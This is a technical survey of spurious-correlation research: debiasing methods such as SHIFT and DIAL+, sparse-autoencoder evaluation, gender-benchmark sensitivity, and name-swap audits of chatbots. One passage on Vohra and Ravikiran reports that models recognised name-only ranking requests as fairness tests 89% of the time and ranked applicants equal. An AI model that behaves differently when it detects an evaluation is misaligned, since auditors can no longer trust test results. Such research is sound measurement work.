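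$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\bigl[s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}\bigr]_+ \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\bigl[m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}\bigr]_+$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The first term pushes each pair in P apart until its similarity falls to m_push, and the second pulls each pair in Q together until it reaches m_pull. Two cars on similar streets differ mainly in the car, so separating them should make W emphasise the car. Both terms matter. In one set of runs, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% without the second and 6.5% without the first.

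This replaces the named attribute with assumptions about the data and the encoder. Most images in each class must share a spurious value that only a minority of images in other classes have. When the encoder places images from different classes close together, the main reason must be that they share a spurious feature. If it does so because the cars themselves look alike, or because one of two nearly identical images is mislabeled, W will exaggerate differences that don't matter. Mertia and colleagues could check the 94.8% only because UrbanCars has labels for both features.

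### The thresholds and the headline score

The method has two similarity thresholds and two margins, and Mertia and colleagues chose all four separately for each dataset on a validation set. They don't say which measure they used to choose them, but worst-group accuracy would require group labels. If they used the official UrbanCars validation set, even overall accuracy would help them choose settings that reduce bias, because that set is balanced like the one for Waterbirds. They report that a broad range of thresholds around the chosen ones gave results within a few points of the best.

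The introduction reports a worst-group accuracy of 81.18% for the new method, which matches the results table's figure for the method with both class prompts and a trained classifier. The table also gives 81.18% as the overall accuracy of the undebiased linear classifier, which seems to be an error. The supplement gives that accuracy as 83.87%, and the text puts the gap between the classifier's overall and worst-group accuracy at 45.16 points, which fits 83.87% but not 81.18%.

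The score with class prompts is less certain. The table gives a standard deviation of 2.28 points over three runs, but one run in the supplement scored only 66.13%. With a trained classifier, the corresponding run scored 83.87%, close to the average in the table. On that evidence, the method roughly doubles the worst-group accuracy of the linear classifier without debiasing.

### How far the UrbanCars result extends

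UrbanCars was built with two controlled spurious features, so researchers can give a method exactly the right attributes and see whether it still fails. One such failure shows that correct names don't guarantee a successful correction, but not how often this happens with natural photographs, where spurious features may be more numerous, harder to describe or correlated with each other. The overlap of 0.58 may also result partly from the dataset's design, since both features contrast the city with the countryside.

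*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests like UrbanCars show only whether a model avoids the known spurious features. High accuracy on UrbanCars therefore doesn't prove that a classifier recognises cars by their shape.

PRISM's results on datasets with one spurious feature are mixed. When Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Waterbirds embeddings, PRISM lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%, so it can do harm even without two overlapping features. On BAR, which contains photographs of actions in typical places, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7% when 1% of the training images broke the usual pattern. The pair method reached 80.0% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on BAR.

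The choice of encoder also made a large difference on UrbanCars. An ordinary linear classifier on DINOv3, a model trained on images without text, reached 80.7% accuracy on the worst group with no debiasing, about the same as the pair method with CLIP. Adding the pair method raised this to 83.9%, or two more images classified correctly out of 62.

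## An occupation classifier: finding gender features by inspecting the model

Researchers can look inside a trained classifier to find the spurious features it relies on, rather than have a language model guess them from the class names. They list the internal features that drive the classifier's predictions, and a person decides which are irrelevant to the task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with a classifier that was supposed to recognise people's professions from their biographies but had mostly learned to recognise their gender. They write that their method, SHIFT, works even when the spurious signals aren't known in advance.

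### Biographies in which gender and profession coincide

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues used its professors and nurses to make two datasets. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

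In the ambiguous set, every nurse is a woman and every woman is a nurse, so no labelled example separates profession from gender. Even Waterbirds includes some waterbirds on land, which Just Train Twice can find. A model that detects only gender would score perfectly on a validation set from the same source as the ambiguous set. Marks and colleagues point out that real data can have this problem when the examples of each class come from different sources.

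They used the ambiguous set to train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, the classifier's output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Because the four groups are equally large, these figures also give the accuracy on two pairs of groups. Let p be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and q the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The output matches gender when the classifier is right about a male professor or female nurse, or wrong about a female professor or male nurse, so

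$$\frac{p+q}{2}=0.619,\qquad \frac{p+(1-q)}{2}=0.874,$$

which gives p ≈ 99% and q ≈ 25%. The classifier was almost always right about the kinds of people in its training data and wrong about three quarters of the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

One way to find out what the classifier uses would be to examine the model's neurons, the individual numbers in its activations. But a neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

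$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here v_i is the direction of dictionary feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps ε(x) small and penalises the sum of the f_i, so that most f_i are zero for any given text. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Training uses no labels, and people work out afterwards what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

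Suppose the activation for one word in a nurse's biography is 2.1 times a feature for female pronouns plus 0.8 times a feature for hospitals, plus a small remainder (the figures are invented). Switching off the pronoun feature replaces 2.1 with zero, which subtracts 2.1 times that feature's direction from the activation and leaves the hospital part unchanged. The steering vectors described earlier also remove a direction, but computing that direction requires labelled groups.

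### How SHIFT works

1. **Find the features that drive the classifier.** For a biography x with profession y, let C(y | x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. The effect of feature i is the increase in loss when the feature is switched off:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i=\bigl[-\log C(y\mid x,\ f_i=0)\bigr]-\bigl[-\log C(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect from gradients, averaged the estimates over the biographies and kept the 67 features with large effects.

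2. **Judge each feature.** For each one, a person reads the passages from a large collection of general text on which it is most active, and the words whose probability changes most when it is switched off. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these made the model more likely to produce female-associated words in women's biographies.

3. **Switch off the irrelevant features.**

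4. **Optionally, retrain.** The classifier trains further on the same ambiguous set, with the irrelevant features still off.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in per cent. For gender, 50% means that the output is unrelated to it.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
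| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 dictionary features off, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining could easily have brought the bias back, as it did for Deng and colleagues on CelebA, because gender still predicts the label perfectly in the ambiguous set. Here the classifier's predictions still matched gender only near 50% of the time, so the 55 features must have carried most of the information about gender that the classifier could use.

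The concept bottleneck classifies a text only by how closely its representation matches each of a set of concepts. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. The neuron row of the table therefore comes from a different procedure, which used the labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with those labels, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%. However, 55 neurons may be too few. In a separate test on grammar, about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 dictionary features and error terms accounted for most of it.

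Selecting dictionary features by human judgement gave the same profession accuracy as selecting them with labels (88.5%), but did 13 points better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues write that the two methods matched, which fits the first result but not the second.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was 43.7% on Gemma-2-2B and 67.9% on Gemma-2-9B without retraining, and 92.4% and 90.3% with it. On Gemma-2-2B, switching features off brought the gender score close to chance (51.6%), but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8%. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 94.2%, so the activations still contained enough information about profession, but the original classifier could no longer use it well. The retraining step that Marks and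 colleagues call optional was therefore essential on these models.

### How much the person has to know

SHIFT doesn't require knowing the signal in advance, in the sense that it needs no gender labels and nobody has to name gender before the search starts. But Marks and colleagues built the ambiguous set around gender and also judged the features, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method works for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

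The person also has to know the task well enough to recognise that a feature is irrelevant. Female pronouns are an easy case. A feature for words like "caring" and "warm" would be harder to judge, because it might reflect what nurses do or how people write about women. With X-rays, someone who found a feature for a metal token in the corner would have to realise that tokens can differ between hospitals. If Marks and colleagues had wanted to predict gender instead, the ambiguous set and the 67 features would have been the same, but they would have kept the features for pronouns and switched off those for hospitals. Lin and colleagues proved that the training data cannot supply the information needed to make this choice, so here it comes from the person's judgement.

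Second, the spurious feature must appear in the dictionary in a form people can read. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and Marks and colleagues note that this part remains uninterpretable. A spurious feature could also be spread over many dictionary features, each with too small an effect to be listed.

Finally, checking the result required gender labels. By the same calculation as above, accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the two groups in the ambiguous set, fell from 99% to about 92.5% after SHIFT. Someone with only that set would see this drop but not the improvement on female professors and male nurses.

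### A score that uses gender labels

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how good a sparse autoencoder is. A good dictionary should have separate features for gender and profession, so that switching off the gender features leaves profession intact. Their spurious correlation removal score is

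$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced set, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are switched off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the balanced set. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. With the figures of Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the neuron version 0.44. Dictionary features chosen with labels would also score 0.86, although their worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower than SHIFT's, because the score uses average accuracy.

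To replace the person, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict gender from the activations. They then rank dictionary features by the size of

$$I_i=(v_i\cdot P)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where P is the probe's weight vector and the bars are the feature's average activity on texts with and without the attribute. A feature ranks high if it points in the direction that the probe uses and is much more active for one gender than for the other. They switch off the top N features. The probe needs a gender label for every text it trains on, so this version starts from the knowledge that SHIFT was meant to do without.

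Another version keeps the features that matter most to the biased profession classifier and asks a language model which are unrelated to profession. This avoids the gender probe, but someone still has to name the concepts to rate, because the language model's instructions list them. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the instructions on 60 hand-labelled examples. The language model's gender ratings then agreed with their own at a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it often rated related features as unrelated.

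The score is meant for comparing autoencoders, and using labels is reasonable for that purpose. A high score shows that the dictionary separates gender from profession well enough for a search with gender labels to find the right features, but a person without those labels might still miss those features.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts nobody had thought of than at detecting or changing concepts someone has already named. The version accepted for the 2026 ICML conference, *Position*, makes the same argument.

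As evidence, Peng and colleagues sort earlier results by whether the concept was given at the start. Autoencoders did poorly when it was. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that dictionary features predicted no better than the original activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning made a model write about a chosen concept better than autoencoders did. Peng and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder has no advantage at detection because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it reconstructs.

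The results were better when the task was to find the concept. Movva and colleagues looked for what makes readers engage with news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. The same five researchers wrote the position paper, so this study is not independent support for it.

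In SHIFT, a person discovers the gender features by reading through the 67 features, but by the time they switch them off, gender is a known concept. By Peng and colleagues' argument, a developer who has found the gender features might do better to correct the model without the dictionary. The Gemma-2-2B results support this only in part. SHIFT without retraining scored 43.7% on the worst group, far below the 86.8% of a concept bottleneck, but with retraining it scored 92.4%.

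Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable dictionary does less harm in discovery, because people can check each concept afterwards, for example by testing whether headlines that contain it get more engagement. For spurious features, switching a feature off shows whether the classifier uses it, but people must still judge whether the feature is irrelevant. Checking can also rule out false alarms, but it can't find concepts that are missing from the dictionary.

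### Four later methods

**CircuitLasso**, the method of Yin and colleagues, speeds up the search for features that matter. Instead of measuring the effect of each dictionary feature, it predicts the profession from all the features at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights A to zero:

$$\min_A\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(y,\,A^{\top}z\bigr)+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

Here z holds the activity of the dictionary features. On Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, with similar accuracy. These times exclude the manual work, which is still necessary. Yin and colleagues inspected the highest-weighted features and picked out those related to gender, so they already knew to look for gender.

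They suggest a useful way to check a feature's description by editing a sentence and seeing whether the feature's activity changes. One feature seemed to stand for words ending in "-self". Its activity was 1.35 on "himself" in one sentence and dropped to zero when they replaced the word with "him".

**Gradient probes** replace the person's judgement with a rule about mistakes. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split the activations of an image classifier into about ten concepts per class, using matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. When the classifier misses a waterbird, the bird itself is still in the picture, so they reason that what was missing was probably the water. For each misclassified image they move the activation a in the direction that would correct the prediction, to a′, and record which concepts switch on or off. With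 I_k equal to 1 when concept k is active and 0 otherwise, the bias score for a class is

$$S_k=\tfrac12\Bigl(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{missed}}\bigl[I_k(a')-I_k(a)\bigr]+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{false alarms}}\bigl[I_k(a)-I_k(a')\bigr]\Bigr)$$

A concept scores high if the correction adds it to missed waterbirds and removes it from landbirds that the model called waterbirds. The reasoning fails if the classifier missed a bird because it was small or half hidden, since the correction would then add bird features. The method also needs class labels, and it needs more informative mistakes than a held-out sample of the ambiguous biographies would contain.

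Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if its score is above 0.55, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with the known biases of Waterbirds and coloured digits. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts were mostly vegetation and open water. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points, but suppressing random concepts did not help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 points, although the flagged concepts were only weakly correlated with sex. One of them, for the blond class, showed long blond hair, which is at least partly the core feature.

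In the coloured-digit experiments, Vitry and colleagues also trained models on digits with no colour bias, which allows a test for false alarms. They conclude that the method doesn't find bias where there is none, and no concept in these models scored above 0.7. But at the threshold they used, 0.55, the method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per unbiased model, depending on the held-out data. Suppressing those concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. Suppression didn't improve worst-group accuracy on the biased models either.

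**DIAL+** uses neither class labels nor human judgement. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to CLIP in three steps:

1. Switch off each dictionary feature in turn for each image, and record which ones change the predicted class.
2. Pick out suspicious images, which lie closer to the centre of another predicted class than to their own, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different prediction.
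3. Treat the features that most often change the prediction on suspicious images as spurious.

DIAL+ then removes the directions of these features from the suspicious images only. The three steps don't separate spurious features from core ones, because a core feature such as beak shape could also change the prediction on a confusing photograph.

On Waterbirds, the result depended heavily on the version of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 69.2% with a large version but only from 41.4% to 42.3% with a smaller one. When Yalavarthi and colleagues named the two backgrounds themselves, the smaller version reached 52.8%, so the automatic search had probably picked the wrong features. On a set of COVID-19 X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.83% to 48.28%. Those percentages match 13 and 14 correct images out of 29, so the gain may be a single image.

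**UNMASK** (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) works on text. As in the work on car images, a language model proposes patterns, but here it reads actual training examples (without their labels) and writes each pattern as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method keeps a pattern if it correlates with a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the method measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

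The rewriting step helps distinguish spurious patterns from those relevant to the task. In film reviews, words of praise correlate strongly with positive labels, but they also express the sentiment the model is meant to detect. When Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote reviews without particular words while keeping the sentiment, predictions hardly changed, and none of the 13 patterns they tested counted as spurious. The step also showed that a model doesn't necessarily use a correlation in the data. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither of the two models they tested relied on it.

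Each pattern is a test that a computer can run, so it can also provide group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used ten patterns from CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and retrained the last layer of a BERT model on groups defined by nine of them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-made labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The rows use different models and datasets, so they don't rank the methods.

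| Method | What marks a feature as spurious | Known bias in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | A person's judgement | Gender in biographies | 24.4 | 89.0 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | A person's judgement | Gender in biographies | 24.4 | 88.7 |
| Gradient probes | Corrections to mistakes | Background in Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 |
| Gradient probes | Corrections to mistakes | Sex in CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 |
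| DIAL+, large CLIP | Influence on suspicious images | Background in Waterbirds | 31.9 | 69.2 |
| DIAL+, large CLIP | Influence on suspicious images | Sex in CelebA | 73.4 | 85.2 |
| UNMASK | Correlation and rewritten texts | Identity terms in comments | 59.0 | 71.8 |

### The missed features that nobody has counted

Every row of the table measures success against a bias that researchers had known about for years. Suppose a hypothetical classifier relies on 20 spurious features, and researchers know about two of them. A method that found those two and three others would appear to find everything on a benchmark, but it would have missed 15.

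UNMASK comes closest to reporting a miss rate. The patterns it found in CivilComments covered six of the eight labeled identity groups. They missed male and female, although gender is among the most studied biases and is easy to express as a list of words. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a method limited to such tests cannot find biases of topic or style. They also ran UNMASK on six parts of a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks, and they could not tell whether that part had no spurious features or had some that their tests could not express.

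*SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for image search, uses a measure that doesn't require a list of known biases. It scores a set of discovered features by how well they predict which images will rank in the top 5% for a query, and reports an average AUC of 0.93. For the query "person" in one collection, the features included smiling, young girls and white shirts. A high score means that the features together account for most of the ranking, but the set could still be missing a spurious feature that affects few images or usually occurs with one already found.

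In a more direct test, one team would plant several spurious features in a dataset, and another would search for them without knowing what they are or how many there are. This would measure the miss rate for planted features, though features that arise by accident may be harder to find.

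## Gender and name tests in which other features change with the group

Even when the attribute is known and every test example has a group label, the difference between a model's outputs for women and men may not measure gender bias. The women and men in the test data usually differ in other ways too, and the difference in outputs may come from those.

As an invented example, suppose a model judges from photographs whether a person could become a manager. It answers yes for 80% of photographs taken in offices and 40% of those taken in kitchens, regardless of who is in them. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women are in offices, and the rest are in kitchens, the model answers yes for 68% of the men and 56% of the women. The measured gap is 12 percentage points, even though the model ignores gender.

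### Predicting gender from the surroundings

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, looked for this problem in four collections of real photographs with gender labels. They took equal numbers of women and men and trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time. The object classifier received only a list of the objects a detector found in the image. The background classifier received the image with the person blacked out, the colour classifier received the image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and the lighting classifier received a similar grid of brightness values. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50%.

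| Benchmark | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| FACET | 70.6 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 49.9 |
| MIAP | 73.3 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| PHASE | 81.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 60.1 |

Objects were the strongest clue in all four collections. Colour was a weak clue outside PHASE, and on COCO-gender it beat guessing by not much more than the variation between training runs (3.9 points).

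### Altering the surroundings

Next, Hirota and colleagues altered each feature at three strengths and measured bias again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the hue or changed the brightness. People shown the most strongly altered images still identified the recorded gender at least 99.5% of the time.

They tested two types of model. Generative models answered 81 questions about each photograph, such as "Is this person selfish?" or whether the person would make a good teacher. The bias score is the difference in the rate of "yes" answers:

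$$\text{gap} = \Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{man}) - \Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{woman})$$

The published scores seem to pool all the questions, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out. A model that favours men as labourers and women as teachers could score zero.

Blurring the background lightly changed the gap by up to 175% of its original size, and masking a tenth of the objects changed it by up to 49%. Adjusting the brightness never changed it by more than 10%. These percentages are large partly because the original gaps were small, always under 4 percentage points. The table gives some examples in percentage points, with the relative change in brackets.

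| Model and benchmark | Original gap | 10% of objects masked | Background lightly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, COCO-gender | −1.13 | −1.48 (31%) | −3.01 (166%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, FACET | 0.65 | 0.92 (41%) | 1.32 (104%) |
| EAGLE-8B, MIAP | 0.75 | 0.58 (23%) | 0.65 (13%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PHASE | 3.82 | 3.88 (2%) | 4.92 (29%) |

The second type was CLIP and similar models, which rank photographs by how well they match a text such as "a photo of a doctor". To get the score, the over-represented gender's share of the top 1,000 images is divided by one half, and the logarithm is taken. If 600 of the 1,000 show men, the score is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. These scores were more stable. Light blurring changed them by up to 43% and masking a tenth of the objects by up to 22%, while changes to colour and brightness mostly had little effect.

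Across benchmarks and features, the better a feature predicted gender, the more the score tended to change when that feature was altered. The correlation was 0.54 for the CLIP-type models and 0.31 for the generative ones.

Hirota and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that current tests measure reactions to spurious features "rather than actual gender bias". If the background had produced the gap, blurring it should have made the gap smaller, but light blurring made it larger in 11 of the 19 combinations of generative model and benchmark that they analysed. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the alterations leave the overall mix of backgrounds unchanged, but blurring every background changes it. Brightness may have had little effect because they changed it by at most 30 steps on a scale of 255, a much milder change than a heavy blur.

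The results show that small bias scores are a poor basis for ranking models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when objects were masked. Before masking, it led the next two models by 0.03 and 0.07 percentage points.

### Reporting how far the score moves

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without spurious features. Nobody can label every feature that might differ between women and men, and image generators, which could produce matched pairs, have biases of their own. They recommend publishing each bias score together with Δ, its average relative change under alterations like theirs. They also suggest combining the two, with a weight α for stability:

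$$\beta = \text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

In their example, they consider a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But with α = 1, β is 0.055 for the first model and 0.045 for the second, so the formula ranks the second as better. It ranks the first as better only when α is above 2. Since Δ is the change divided by the original score, β is the bias plus α times the absolute change. Reporting the absolute change would be clearer and would avoid the huge percentages that appear when a score is close to zero.

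A sensitivity test also covers only the features that someone thought to alter. Hirota and colleagues chose their features partly because simple image processing could change them. The generative models they tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Whether a gap caused by backgrounds counts as bias depends on what the test is for. Someone searching for photographs of doctors sees mostly men whether the model responded to the men or to the rooms around them. But a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which of the two caused the gap.

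### Changing only the name

With text, a tester can avoid differences in surroundings by sending the same request twice and changing only the user's name. The test needs no group labels on real people, because the tester assigns the group. Economists used this method first. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications and found that applications with names like Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

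Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, applied it to ChatGPT at OpenAI. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it is judging, such as a job applicant. They drew on 1.1 million English prompts from paying users and kept only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer could have changed what the user wrote next. They generated answers as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. ChatGPT received the name through its memory feature or the profile users can write about themselves.

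To keep the chats private, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, compare the answers, and they published only aggregate results. They gave GPT-4o the request and two answers, without indicating which name had received which, and asked whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. When they included the names, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the names.

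Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so some pairs will look like stereotypes by chance. The score for a request x therefore subtracts the reversed cases:

$$h(x) = \Pr(\text{stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot chooses education half the time for both women and men. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another quarter, the reverse will happen, so the score is 0. If the chatbot instead chooses education 60% of the time for women and 40% for men, those rates become 0.36 and 0.16, and the score is the difference, 0.20.

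On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality.

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate was about twice as high when the name came from the memory feature as when it came from the user's profile. This may be partly because the profile comes with instructions saying that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

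The racial results are less certain than the gender results because GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race. On answers to public prompts, the correlation between its ratings and the average human rating was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons, 0.67 for Black–White and 0.34 for Hispanic–White. Racial stereotypes generally received lower scores than gender stereotypes, but GPT-4o may have failed to detect some that people would have noticed.

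OpenAI still uses a version of this test. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it compared male and female names on more than 600 prompts, again with GPT-4o as the grader. It chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, then divided the result by 10 to estimate the rate in ordinary use. This correction is rough, because prompts that often produce bias in GPT-4o-mini may produce it at a different rate in GPT-5.6. The prompts may also miss stereotypes that only newer models produce.

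### Name swaps on current models

Earlier name-swap studies differed on which groups language models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which Black women received the least favourable advice and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that the direction of bias changed between older and newer models. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically White or Black name, and asked whether to invite each one to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models from 2024 or later either showed no clear difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini,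 from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from 2023.

These averages can hide many cases in which the name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B's decisions differed between the two names in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of all pairs. The net gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the White name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also found that changing the name on a résumé could change its score without consistently favouring one group. It argues that such arbitrary treatment is harmful in itself, although comparing group averages will not detect it.

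In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked each model to rate applicants from 1 to 5, to accept or reject them, and to rank four at a time. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names, and the results rule out all but a small disadvantage in ranking. For lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a disadvantage as large as an earlier study of charity applications had reported.

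Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. When the four applicants differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applicants also differed in quality, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on the rankings from those requests.

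Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly mistook the effect of weaker applications for racial bias, an error that a name swap should prevent. In a smaller experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the Black names in that sample had been attached to weaker applications than the White names. When they compared the names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

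### What else a name signals

Even a perfect swap changes more than race or gender. A name can suggest social class, religion or nationality, and because names go in and out of fashion, it can also suggest age. Suppose a model gives these average ratings to identical applications (the figures are invented):

| | Names common in richer families | Names common in poorer families |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.8 | 3.4 |
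| Black | 3.7 | 3.3 |

If the White names on the tester's list come mostly from richer families and the Black names mostly from poorer ones, the test will show a gap of about 0.5, of which only 0.1 is due to race and 0.4 is due to class. This is the same problem as with the photographs of offices and kitchens, except that here the second feature is part of the name.

A name can also be an ambiguous signal of gender or religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

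A model may also fail to connect a name with the group it is meant to signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess a user's race as Black, White or unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time. When the prompt contained only a typically Black first name, GPT-5.2 did so 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 4.7% to 11.2% of the time. These low rates make it harder to interpret a test that finds no bias, because the model may treat Black and White users alike or may not have connected the name with race. However, a model might associate a name with a race and still decline to guess.

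### Using many names or stating the attribute

One remedy is to use many names, which averages out the quirks of individual ones, such as a name shared with a celebrity. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each combination of race and gender, and checked that no single name was responsible for the result. But averaging doesn't remove a class difference that runs through the whole list. To separate race from class, the tester needs an estimate of the class each name suggests, and enough names suggesting richer and poorer families within each race to fill all four cells of the table above. If every Black name on the list suggests a poorer family and every White name a richer one, no analysis can separate race from class, just as none could separate profession from gender in the labelled biographies of male professors and female nurses.

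Agreement between lists of names can be weak evidence that they measure the effect of race. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with little overlap and measured how each changed a model's answers compared with giving no name. For users of the same race, the changes had a correlation of about 0.99 between lists. The correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99, so most of the change seems to come from adding a name of any kind.

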